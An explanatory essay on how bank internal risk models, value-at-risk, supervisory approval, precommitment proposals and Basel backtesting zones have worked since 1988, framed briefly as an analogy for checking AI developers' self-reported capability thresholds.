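# Bank internal risk models, their supervisors and international review, and what they offer AI oversight

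## What bank capital rules are and who checks the numbers

Bank capital rules require a bank to fund part of its lending and trading with money it does not have to pay back, mainly its shareholders' money. The amount depends on how risky the bank's assets are. Since the late 1990s, many large banks have estimated much of that risk with their own statistical models. They began with trading portfolios, using value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. Later they modeled ordinary loans too. A supervisor, the public authority that oversees individual banks, has to approve the models, and international bodies examine the rules and the supervisors.

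A bank is usually in the best position to measure the risk it creates, because it knows its borrowers and trading positions better than outsiders do. But it also gains when the measurement comes out low, so outsiders need some other reason to rely on the figure. This arrangement deals with that problem, which also arises when an AI developer reports whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that should trigger a safeguard or a halt. The developer knows the model best, and it avoids delay and expense if it finds that the model falls below the threshold.

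### What capital is and why banks must have it

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, such as loans, bonds, cash and buildings. Its liabilities are what it owes, above all to depositors. Its common equity, the core of its capital, is the difference between the two. When a borrower defaults and the bank writes off a loan of €1 million, assets and equity both fall by €1 million. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), in *Bank regulation and supervision*, stress that this happens instantly, without managers or supervisors deciding who should bear the loss. Regulators also count certain kinds of debt as capital, because the holders have agreed to be repaid after depositors. That debt absorbs losses only when the bank fails or when a trigger event causes the debt to be converted into equity or written off.

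Capital is a small part of a bank's funding. Buch (2025), in *Reviewing the Pillar 2 requirement methodology*, puts deposits at 64% of the funding of large euro-area banks, bonds at 17% and capital at 7%. Most depositors can withdraw their money on demand, while the loans it finances may run for decades. If depositors suspect that a bank owes more than it owns, each has a reason to withdraw before the others, because the last to withdraw bear the shortfall. These runs can spread well beyond one bank. Esho and colleagues count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970 and cite an estimate that the median crisis in a high-income country cost about 35% of GDP in lost output over three years.

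Banks that chose their own capital levels would probably hold less than would be best for everyone else, even though their shareholders don't want to lose money either. *Understanding the banking sector capital framework in the European Union*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank (ECB) by Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, gives the usual explanation that capital can cost a bank more than debt does. Tax systems treat the two differently, and lenders who expect a government rescue charge the bank less than its risk would warrant.

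### Risk-weighted assets

The simplest requirement would be a fixed percentage of everything the bank owns. The leverage ratio is a rule of this type, and it requires capital of at least 3% of total exposure. It comes from the Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors and central banks that writes the common standards. The rule's weakness is that two banks of equal size need equal capital even if one lends to stable governments and the other to speculative builders.

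The main requirement therefore scales each asset by its estimated risk before taking a percentage:

*risk-weighted assets = (exposure 1 × weight 1) + (exposure 2 × weight 2) + …*

*minimum capital = 8% × risk-weighted assets*

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* requires common equity to supply at least 4.5 percentage points of the 8%. The total covers losses on loans, losses from market movements, and operational losses such as those from fraud or failed systems. Buffers and bank-specific requirements are added to the 8% minimum. *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework* (Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, 2026) puts the 2026 requirement for large euro-area banks at about 11.2% of risk-weighted assets for common equity alone.

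Capital is meant to cover unexpected losses. A bank with thousands of business loans knows that some will go bad every year, and its accounts already include provisions for the average loss. The capital requirement is for a year when far more loans go bad than usual. Such years are rare, so the risk weight is hard to check against experience.

In the standardised approach, regulators fix risk weights in advance. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* assigns a weight of 0% to a loan to a government with a top credit rating and 150% to a loan to a government rated below B–. Rated loans to other banks carry between 20% and 150%. A bank needs permission to determine its weights with an internal model instead, which is its own method for estimating risk.

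Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans, all with a standardised weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are then €100 billion, and its minimum capital is €8 billion. If the bank gets permission to use its own model, and the model produces an average weight of 50%, risk-weighted assets fall to €50 billion and the minimum to €4 billion, even though the loans are the same.

Real gaps can be wider than this one. Dzezulskis and colleagues give the average weights that large euro-area banks reported in 2025 under each method. The table applies them to €100 billion of loans.

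| €100 billion of | Method | Average risk weight | Minimum capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans in the example | Standardised | 100% | €8.0 billion |
| Loans in the example | Internal model | 50% | €4.0 billion |
| Corporate loans | Standardised | 83% | €6.6 billion |
| Corporate loans | Internal model | 43% | €3.4 billion |
| Real estate loans | Standardised | 48% | €3.8 billion |
| Real estate loans | Internal model | 13% | €1.0 billion |

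Other rules limit how far a model can lower a bank's capital requirement. A bank with only the modelled real estate loans would be constrained by the leverage ratio, which requires €3 billion whatever the risk weights. An output floor now also prevents model-based risk-weighted assets from falling below a fixed share of the standardised figure. With the floor fully in force at the Basel Committee's share of 72.5%, the bank in the example would need €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion.

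### The reward for a low figure

The saving matters to shareholders because it raises the return on each euro they have put in. Suppose the €100 billion of loans earn €800 million a year when the bank has €8 billion of capital, a return of 10%. If the bank replaces half of that capital with debt at 3% interest, it pays an extra €120 million in interest and its profit falls to €680 million. But shareholders now have only €4 billion invested, so their return rises to 17%. The bank could instead keep its €8 billion of capital and make twice as many loans.

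Then suppose the loans lose €5 billion in a bad year. A bank with €8 billion of capital survives, but if it has only €4 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the remaining €1 billion falls on creditors, deposit insurance or the taxpayer. The owners therefore get all the benefit of a low risk figure in good years but bear only part of the loss when it is wrong. Managers may have an even stronger incentive than owners to keep the figure low. Esho and colleagues say one recurring cause of missed risks is pay that depends on short-term growth or volume of business, which banks can rarely claw back.

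A particular low figure may still be accurate. Regulators let banks use models because fixed weights are crude, and a careful lender with good collateral runs less risk than those weights imply. The averages in the table above also describe different pools of loans, so part of each gap may reflect real differences between borrowers. Dzezulskis and colleagues write that the corporate figures in Europe also diverge because many companies there have no external credit rating, and unrated companies generally get high standardised weights.

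Still, according to Esho and colleagues, the Basel Committee's own analysis and academic studies found that differences in the underlying risk could not explain much of the divergence between modelled and standardised weights. They also plot the average risk weight of 21 of the world's largest banks from 1994 to 2024 and find a steady decline, which, taken at face value, would mean that banks had become safer. But the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 came in the middle of that decline, and Esho and colleagues suggest that the way banks calculated the weights was perhaps partly responsible for the fall. The decline could reflect banks deliberately understating risk, honest optimism after quiet years, or a shift towards assets that receive lenient weights under the rules.

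### The bank, the supervisor and the international bodies

Checks on the figure begin inside the bank. For trading risk, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a risk control unit that is independent of the traders and reports directly to senior management. A different unit, separate from the people who designed and built the model, must validate the model at the start and at least once a year after that. Validation includes testing whether the model's assumptions understate risk and comparing its past predictions with what happened. Internal or external auditors also review the whole system every year. However, most of these people work for the bank, and the bank pays any external auditor, so their independence is limited.

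The supervisor is the next layer of checks. A bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to use an internal model for its capital requirement, for loans as well as for trading. Before approving a trading model, the supervisor must be satisfied that the bank's risk management is sound, that enough of its staff understand sophisticated models, and that the model has a record of reasonable accuracy. It may insist on a trial period first. The bank needs fresh approval for any significant change, and it must give the supervisor access to the model's specifications and parameters on request. The Committee also forbids a bank to leave a trading desk out of its application on the grounds that the standardised approach would give that desk a lower requirement.

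A supervisor who is not convinced by a bank's model can refuse to approve it, and the bank then has to use the standardised approach. The supervisor can also allow the model but impose an add-on, which is extra capital to make up for the model's suspected or known deficiencies. The fallback matters to the supervisor's bargaining position because a refusal makes the bank's business more expensive without stopping it.

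In most countries the supervisor is a national authority, but in the euro area the ECB directly supervises 112 large banking groups across 21 countries. It does this through teams that combine its own staff with national supervisors. Dzezulskis and colleagues report that about two-thirds of these groups were using internal models for at least one type of risk in September 2025.

International bodies sit above the supervisors, and the Basel Committee is the main one for capital rules. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank. Herstatt had lost heavily on foreign exchange, much of it through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, and its collapse did damage in several countries. The governors wanted to stop banks from escaping supervision by doing business abroad. Competition between countries later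 became another motive, because a country with a low capital requirement gives its banks an advantage over foreign rivals. The Committee issued its first common capital standard, with the 8% minimum, in 1988. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

The Basel Committee is influential, but under its *Charter* it has no formal supranational power and its decisions "do not have legal force". It decides by consensus. Members commit to putting the standards into their own law by an agreed date and to submitting to reviews, but a standard binds a bank only when the bank's jurisdiction has enacted it. The standards are minimums, so a country may be stricter. A country can also comply without allowing internal models at all.

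Countries also use this freedom to require less capital or to apply the rules late. Dzezulskis and colleagues estimate that the European Union's departures from the Basel text lower the capital that its large banks need by roughly 10%, or €123 billion. These departures include lighter treatment of loans to small businesses and of banks' stakes in insurance companies. The Basel Committee finished the last part of Basel III, the package that followed the financial crisis, in 2017. In the spring of 2026, the US rules to carry out that part were still only a proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*. The Basel Committee reports that, with few exceptions, its members have announced that banks must apply the standards by April 2027 or earlier. In the slower cases, banks will start applying them nearly a decade after the Committee agreed on them.

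International review is also limited in scope. In the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), experts from other member countries compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text line by line. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) expressly excludes from these assessments whether supervision works well in practice. The International Monetary Fund assesses that in its Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), which examines a country's whole financial system. In developing countries, it conducts the FSAP with the World Bank. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, coordinates the monitoring of financial reforms for the G20.

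None of these bodies approves an individual bank's model. The Basel Committee comes closest in the thematic assessments of its *RCAP*, which check whether individual banks calculate their ratios consistently across countries. They can show that one bank's figure is out of line with the others, but the bank's supervisor still decides whether it may use the model.

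## 1988 to 1996: banks' own models enter the rules

The first common capital standard gave banks no part in measuring their own risk. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), better known as the Basel Accord, assigned every asset a weight of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100%. A home mortgage generally had a weight of 50% and a loan to a company 100%, regardless of the company's finances. The Committee conceded that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements", but it wanted to keep them simple. It gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach the minimum, which was capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets.

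The Accord dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not repay. It largely left out market risk, the risk of losses from price movements. The Committee considered an extra weight for fixed-rate government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, but postponed the decision.

This omission mattered more as banks traded more. According to the Chicago Fed's *Bank Capital for Market Risk* (1996), actively traded instruments grew from 1.3% of the assets of large US commercial banks in 1979 to 13.2% in 1994. In 1995 the British bank Barings collapsed after a huge bet on Japanese share prices. It had made the bet with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Derivatives let a trader take a large position with little money.

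### The fixed formula of 1993 and the banks' objections

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Treatment of Market Risks* (1993) proposed capital requirements for trading in bonds, shares and foreign exchange. For each bond or share, a bank would hold capital against specific risk, meaning trouble at its issuer. It would hold additional capital against general market risk, such as a rise in interest rates or a fall in the whole stock market. Regulators would set the percentages, and the bank would add up the resulting charges.

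The Basel Committee's *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord* (1995) reports that nearly everyone who commented accepted that banks should hold capital against their trading risks. The banks disliked the formula, which they said gave too little credit for diversification, although losses in one market often coincide with gains in another. It also worked poorly for options, whose value does not move in proportion to the price of the underlying asset. The most sophisticated banks already had models they considered far more accurate, and they did not want to pay for a second system that served only the regulators.

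Banks had an interest in a lower requirement, but the point about diversification was sound. Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, also found that adding up separate charges makes the requirement too high for a large, diversified bank. The Chicago Fed noted that all shares carried the same charge, which gave banks a perverse incentive to switch to riskier shares and take more risk with the same capital.

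### The test of 1994

The Committee examined the banks' models for itself. In the second half of 1994 its task force put together a portfolio of about 350 positions and asked fifteen banks in the major financial centres to calculate the portfolio's value-at-risk (VaR). All of them used the same date, confidence level and horizon.

The Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) describes the raw answers as "quite disparate". Some of the spread came from ambiguities in how banks entered the portfolio, and some from differences in how well they measured options. After the task force allowed for both, slightly more than half of the answers were fairly close together, but the overall spread was still significant. Some banks used only a few months of past prices, while others used several years. They also combined the risks from interest rates,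 currencies and shares in different ways.

The Committee found these results "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead, which seems generous. Even close agreement would not have proved the models right, because the exercise compared them with one another and not with later losses. But it did show which choices caused much of the disagreement, and regulators could set or limit those choices. In April 1995 the Committee therefore proposed letting banks use their own models if they followed common rules on the main parameters.

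The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries accepted the plan that December (Raghavan, 1995), and the Committee published the amendment to the Accord in January 1996. National authorities had until the end of 1997 to apply it. Banks without an approved model would use a standardised approach developed from the 1993 formula.

### How a bank calculates value-at-risk

Historical simulation, one of the two methods banks commonly used, applies past price movements to the portfolio a bank holds today. Suppose a bank owns €60 million of shares and €40 million of government bonds, and has price records for the last 300 trading days.

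The bank first lists the percentage change in share and bond prices on each of the 300 days. It then applies each day's changes to its present holdings. On a day when shares fell by 4% and bonds rose by 0.5%, today's portfolio would have lost €2.4 million on the shares and gained €0.2 million on the bonds, a net loss of €2.2 million. This gives 300 hypothetical profits and losses, which the bank ranks from the largest loss to the largest profit. The top of the list might look like this:

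| Rank | Change in shares | Change in bonds | Loss on today's portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0% | +0.5% | €2.20 million |
| 2 | −3.0% | −0.2% | €1.88 million |
| 3 | −3.1% | +0.4% | €1.70 million |
| 4 | −2.0% | −0.5% | €1.40 million |
| 5 | −2.3% | +0.2% | €1.30 million |

The fourth-largest loss is €1.4 million. The portfolio would have lost more than that on exactly three of the 300 days, or 1%, so €1.4 million is the one-day VaR at 99% confidence. The method accounts for diversification without a separate step because each row contains share and bond movements that happened together.

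The result does not depend on how bad the worst three days were. If the largest loss had been €20 million, VaR would still be €1.4 million. But the choice of period can change the figure a lot, since 300 calm days would give a low VaR for the same holdings.

The other common method, variance-covariance, calculates VaR from the volatility of each price and the correlations between prices, and often assumes that price changes follow a bell curve. The 1994 test found no systematic difference between the two methods' results.

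### The 1996 parameters and the capital formula

The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) required banks to calculate VaR daily, using a 99% confidence level, a ten-day horizon and at least one year of data. Banks had been using confidence levels between 90% and 99%, so the Committee chose the cautious end of existing practice. Many banks used a one-day horizon, which suits traders who can sell their positions within a day. The Committee chose ten days because a bank may find no buyers in a crisis. The one-year minimum was meant to stop banks from relying on a few quiet months, and the Committee's tests suggested that it would also bring different banks' figures closer together.

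A bank could multiply its one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16, instead of simulating ten-day movements directly. This shortcut works if price changes on different days are independent and equally variable. In the example, €1.4 million becomes about €4.4 million. The shortcut is unreliable for options, and the Committee allowed banks to use it for options only during a transitional period.

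The capital requirement was then:

*capital = the larger of (a) yesterday's VaR and (b) m × the average VaR of the last 60 business days, where m is at least 3*

If the bank's average over the 60 days was also €4.4 million, it needed about €13.3 million of capital for a portfolio worth €100 million. To combine this with the requirement for loans, the bank multiplied it by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, and added the result, about €166 million, to its risk-weighted assets. The requirement nearly always equalled part (b), because yesterday's VaR was larger only when it was more than three times the 60-day average. Using an average also reduced daily swings in the requirement.

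The Committee gave way to the banks on correlations before issuing the final rules. The 1995 proposal let a bank count offsetting movements within a category, such as interest rates, but made it add up the VaR of the different categories, as if the worst happened in all of them at once. The Committee's reason was that correlations may break down in unusual markets. The 1996 version let a bank use past correlations across categories too, if the supervisor was satisfied with how the bank measured them.

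It was stricter about specific risk. Banks had offered little evidence that their models captured the risk that a bond issuer would default, so the modelled charge for specific risk had to be at least half the standardised charge.

### Why regulators multiplied the banks' figure

Banks objected to the multiplier more than to most of the package. Some said their models were precise enough to need no multiplier, and others warned that a factor of 3 would remove the incentive to use models. The Committee replied that VaR is a daily measure of risk, whereas capital has to cover losses that build up over a long bad period.

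It also listed weaknesses the models shared. Extreme price movements are more common than the bell curve implies, and volatility and correlations can change abruptly. Most models measured positions at the end of the day and missed the risks traders took during the day. The models could not capture exceptional events, and many relied on simplified valuations of complex instruments.

The Committee chose the number 3 by judgement. In its 1995 paper it wrote that many such problems were very difficult to quantify, and that even with good numbers someone would have to decide how far to guard against rare events. It kept the factor of 3 as a minimum. A supervisor could set it higher for a bank with weak risk management, and it would also rise if the bank's model did poorly in backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with what then happened.

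The Basel Committee (1996) reported in December that, even after the multiplication, internal models generally required less capital than the standardised approach, as estimated from the actual portfolios of several major banks. The Committee saw the lower requirement as proper recognition of diversification and a useful reward for building good models. The comparison could not show how much of the reduction came from diversification and how much from models that missed risks.

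A multiplier also does little to protect against a bank that understates its VaR. If the bank reports half its true VaR, its capital requirement falls by half, whether the multiplier is 3 or 10. The Chicago Fed feared that banks would use one model to manage risk and build another to minimise capital, and it saw essentially no way for a regulator to check that the reported figure was the one management used. The Committee responded mainly by requiring banks to tie the model closely to their daily risk management.

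### Precommitment, the rival proposal

Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, proposed a way around this problem. A bank would name the largest trading loss it could make over the next period and hold that much capital. If its losses exceeded that figure, it would pay a penalty. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) analysed how a bank with insured deposits would respond to such a rule.

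The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for public comment on the idea in July, in the same issue of the Federal Register as the Board's proposal to adopt internal models. It suggested a period of three or six months, or less if the regulator could monitor trading closely enough. The penalty might be a fine, a punitive capital requirement or a restriction on trading, and it would grow with the excess loss.

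A simple case shows why a bank might then choose an honest figure. Suppose each euro of committed capital costs the bank 2 cents per quarter, and the fine is €2 for every euro of loss above the commitment. Raising the commitment by one euro costs 2 cents for certain and saves €2 if losses exceed it. The extra euro is therefore worth committing as long as the chance of exceeding the commitment is above 1%, and the bank stops when the chance falls to 1%. The regulator gets 99% coverage without knowing anything about the portfolio, because it has only to set the fine:

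*chance of exceeding the commitment = cost of a euro of capital ÷ fine per euro of excess loss*

The Board saw a statistical reason to prefer this to approving models. Nobody can estimate very rare losses with much precision, and backtests often fail to detect a model that seriously understates them. A commitment would also reflect things that VaR leaves out, such as how quickly managers cut positions when losses begin. The bank would bear the cost of its own errors, holding idle capital if its figure was too high and facing penalties if it was too low.

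### The New York pilot

The New York Clearing House Association, an organisation of large banks, ran a trial of the approach with ten banks for four quarters, from October 1996 to September 1997. Eight of the banks were American, one was Swiss and one Japanese. Before each quarter, every bank told its regulator how much capital it would commit, and afterwards it reported its trading profit or loss. American Banker's *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed* reports that the banks chose the figures by running statistical models, having experienced traders check whether the predictions made sense, and taking the result to the chairman.

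No participating bank lost more than it had committed. In *Pilot Exercise*, Jill Considine (1998), president of the Clearing House, presents this as part of the participants' case that precommitment was a workable replacement for internal models. The report gives the views of the banks that took part.

The results are much weaker evidence than they appear. All 40 quarterly results were profits, so the commitments never had to cover a loss. The profits included customer fees, dealing margins and interest, which made a quarterly loss less likely. Markets were also fairly calm, as the participants acknowledged. Turbulence arrived only in October 1997, just after the pilot ended, and the participants said it would not have changed their methods.

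The banks' commitments were generally well below what they estimated they would need under the internal models approach. Considine takes this as a sign that the multiplier of 3 was excessive, but the banks also faced no real penalty beyond embarrassment. They had assumed that the only sanction for an excess loss would be public disclosure, and the published table did not name them. The commitments also varied greatly relative to profits. One bank's quarterly profits were five to seven times its commitment, while another's never reached its commitment. The participants attributed this to different portfolios, attitudes to risk and views about capital. An outsider could not tell whether any of the commitments was prudent without the underlying data.

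### The penalty problem

Bankers complained that a fine for excessive losses would fall on a bank just after it had lost money. The Chicago Fed pointed out that ordinary loan contracts do something similar when they raise a troubled borrower's interest rate. But a bank's regulator also wants to keep the bank solvent, and a large fine uses up the capital the rule is supposed to preserve. Prescott (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, found the proposed schedules of fines inefficient and concluded that they might require very high fines.

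The threat of a penalty is also weakest for banks close to failure, which most need it. Such a bank may gamble with what it has left, since a win could save it and a fine would not matter once it had failed. The Board considered admitting only well-capitalised banks, which would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a sound bank can become weak within a quarter. Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, concluded that the approach works when banks have unlimited capital and cannot fail, but not when they can fail.

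Regulators might not impose the penalties anyway. The Board wanted the power to suspend them when extreme price movements reflected wider economic instability, and it asked whether the prospect of a waiver would weaken the incentive. Banks that expect a waiver in a general crisis have less reason to hold capital against that crisis.

Daripa and Varotto found another problem, which was that shareholders pay the penalty but managers choose the risks. A manager who wants to become a star trader gains from a big win without sharing fully in a loss. They suggested that a bank which exceeded its commitment should be put on probation under fixed rules, so that managers who valued their freedom to take risks would stand to lose it.

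Regulators never adopted precommitment, probably mainly because the penalty remained unresolved. The Board had described fines as especially effective, while the banks in the pilot wanted disclosure alone. The banks also wanted precommitment to replace internal models, which would have required the Basel Committee's agreement. That agreement would have been hard to get by the end of the pilot, because US agencies had already written the 1996 amendment into national rules, as the OCC (1996), the supervisor of national banks, announced. The rules were due to take effect for large trading banks in January 1998. Supervisors would therefore have to judge the banks' models with the same backtests that the Board had found weak.

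## Testing trading models against daily results since 1996

A trading model makes a prediction that a supervisor can check the next day. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of €1.4 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Each such day is called an exception. The bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, roughly a year, and the supervisor compares the count with the number expected from a correct model.

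The Basel Committee published its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of “Backtesting”* in January 1996 and later reprinted it in Basel II. The framework requires a formal count, every quarter, of the days on which losses exceeded the model's value-at-risk (VaR) estimate. Capital has to cover ten-day losses, but the test uses one-day VaR because a large bank changes its positions so much in ten days that the result would say little about the original portfolio.

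### False alarms and missed faults

If the model is correct, each day has a 1% chance of being an exception. If the days are also independent of one another, the number of exceptions in 250 days follows the binomial distribution:

*chance of exactly k exceptions = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ*

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. A correct model averages 250 × 0.01, or 2.5 exceptions. Its chance of having none is 0.99²⁵⁰, about 8%. The chances of zero through four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more. Its chance of ten or more is only about 0.03%.

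A supervisor who rejected every model with at least five exceptions would therefore reject about one correct model in nine each year. A higher limit would make these false alarms rarer but would let more bad models through. A model whose VaR covers only 98% of days will average five exceptions a year, twice as many as it should, yet it has a 43.9% chance of producing four or fewer, in which case the supervisor would miss the fault.

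The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities for several levels of coverage, and the table below is derived from them.

| Share of days the VaR really covers | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of 0–4 | Chance of 5–9 | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
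| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Even these small differences in coverage matter for capital. If daily results follow a bell curve, a VaR that covers 98% of days is about 12% too low, and one that covers 97% is about 19% too low. The test is poor at exposing moderate errors like these, though it easily exposes gross ones. If a bank reported half its true VaR, its losses would exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days, or some 30 times a year.

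Using four years of results and a limit of 16 exceptions would cut the false alarm rate to about 5% and the chance of missing a model with 98% coverage to about 15%. But a bank's portfolio and model can change a lot in four years, and the supervisor would have to wait longer to act. The Committee chose one year as a compromise.

### The three zones

No single limit makes both errors rare, so the Committee divided the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, where the count gives no reason to doubt the model. Five to nine put it in the amber zone (called yellow in the 1996 text), where the model may be sound or faulty. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty.

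The zone determines the multiplier that the bank applies to its risk figure:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in the 1996 rules | Multiplier in the current standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

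The increases are meant to bring the model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of 98%. If daily results follow a bell curve, the correct VaR is then about 1.14 times the reported one, and scaling a multiplier of 3 by 1.14 gives roughly 3.4. When it chose the increases, the Committee also considered that large losses are more common than the bell curve implies.

In the earlier example, a bank with an average ten-day VaR of €4.4 million needed €13.3 million of capital. With five exceptions it would need €15.1 million, and with ten, €17.7 million. The current multipliers are lower because banks apply them to a generally larger figure, an expected shortfall based on a period of market stress. The maximum increase is still one third.

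Raising the multiplier by a third is a weak deterrent on its own, because even at the maximum multiplier, a bank that reported half its true VaR would hold a third less capital than an honest bank in the green zone. The supervisor's power to withdraw permission to use the model is a stronger deterrent.

### Sorting exceptions by cause

In the amber zone, the supervisor has some discretion over the increase in the multiplier. The Basel Committee wanted to avoid punishing banks for bad luck, but the multiplier should generally go up unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. The bank must document and explain every exception, and the 1996 framework sorts the explanations into four groups.

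| Cause | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data or calculations | The bank misreports the positions of an overseas office | Raise the multiplier and have the bank fix the model; in severe cases, consider withdrawing it |
| An imprecise model | The model uses too few maturities for interest rates | Raise the multiplier if this bank has the problem more often than others |
| Bad luck or unexpected markets | Volatility jumps, or prices stop moving together as they used to | Often no increase, since nearly all models may miss such episodes |
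| Trading during the day | Traders change their positions and lose money before the close | Consider an increase |

The third cause is the hardest to judge because exceptions tend to happen on days when prices move a lot, so a bank can almost always blame unusual markets. The supervisor can ask for separate backtests of individual trading units, which may show that the problem comes from one of them. The supervisor can also look at the size of each loss, since a loss far beyond VaR is more worrying than one just above it.

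Supervisors have much less discretion in the red zone, where they should raise the multiplier automatically except in the most extraordinary circumstances. The Committee had in mind a sudden, lasting change in how markets behave, which could cause ten exceptions in quick succession for a single reason. The binomial calculation does not apply to such a run because it assumes that exceptions are independent. An early critic in *Panel Discussion* noted that the framework treats a year as 250 independent experiments, and complained that the consequences of failure were vague and largely up to the regulators.

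The count also depends on how a bank defines its daily result. VaR estimates the possible loss on the positions held at the end of the previous day, but the daily result can include fees and the results of trades made during the day. Suppose VaR is €1.4 million, the positions lose €1.6 million, and the bank earns €0.5 million in fees. The net loss is €1.1 million, so the bank records no exception even though its positions lost more than the VaR estimate. Trades made during the day can also cause exceptions by adding losses that the model was not meant to cover.

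The remedy is to calculate a hypothetical result, the profit or loss the bank would have made if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. In 1996 the Committee only urged banks to become able to do this. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson found in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* that most banks were still validating their models with results that included fees, commissions and trading during the day. The current standard excludes fees and commissions. It requires banks to count exceptions on both the actual and the hypothetical result and use the higher count.

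### Cautious figures in calm markets

Outsiders could not see how the models performed until supervisors and researchers had collected several years of results. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) published the first direct evidence in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, which used daily figures from six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. O'Brien was one of the two economists who had proposed precommitment.

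The six banks had 16 exceptions in 3,640 bank-days, when correct models would have produced about 36. Fourteen of the 16 fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. The exception rate was about 3.6% in those three turbulent months, when the models understated risk, and close to zero in the calmer rest of the period, when they overstated it.

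Only one of the six banks had more than three exceptions over the period. The other five would have stayed in the green zone throughout, even though some of their losses were far larger than predicted, because the test counted exceptions without considering their size. One bank had three exceptions, and its losses on those days exceeded VaR by an average of almost six standard deviations of its daily results. If daily results followed a bell curve, even a loss two standard deviations beyond VaR would be virtually impossible.

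Berkowitz and O'Brien give several reasons for the caution. Fees raised the reported profits, and subtracting each bank's average profit from its daily results raised the average exception rate to about 1%. Some banks added up the VaR of separate portfolios without allowing for diversification. A bank also had an incentive to overestimate its VaR, because its multiplier could rise if it had too many exceptions but not if it had too few. The banks with the least modelling experience had the most conservative figures.

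The banks' models were slow to react partly because the rules required at least a year of data. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared them with a simple statistical model that ignored the banks' positions and predicted volatility from recent profits and losses. For four of the five banks that had exceptions, the simple model's VaR was 80% to 250% higher between August and October 1998 than in the previous three months. The banks' own VaR ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher. Over the whole period, the simple model generally required less capital, and losses beyond its VaR were no larger.

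The overstatement was even clearer in Canada. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, extracted daily figures from graphs in the annual reports of the six largest Canadian banks. They found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when 74 were expected. Every bank would have passed the test easily, but a figure that losses almost never exceed is little use for judging how much risk a bank is taking.

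A supervisor could also treat too few exceptions as a warning, but one year of data would seldom be enough. A correct model has an 8% chance of a year without exceptions, and about a 0.7% chance of two such years in a row. The warning would matter even though overstating VaR makes a bank hold more capital, because a bank that overstates VaR in calm markets can still understate it badly in a crisis.

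### The clusters of 2007 to 2009

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR), and their average VaR was about twice the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. After that date, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. Over a 250-day year, that is roughly 7 to 10 exceptions at each of the first three banks and about 12 and 25 at the others.

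The average VaR of the two worst-performing banks was less than 30% of the loss level that their actual losses exceeded on 1% of days. Most of the five banks calculated VaR by historical simulation, using between one and five years of past prices. A bank with three years of calm data in its model needs months of turbulence before its VaR changes much. The banks also added new market data with an average lag of about a month. Their VaR rose only slowly until late 2008.

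Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%, because the low rate in the quiet years offset the high rate in the crisis. A longer sample makes the ordinary count more precise, but it can also hide a model that fails in a crisis, when the bank needs it. Tests for clustering rejected independence between exceptions at every bank. The Basel count does not include such a test, which would be hard to use on a bank with only a few exceptions a year.

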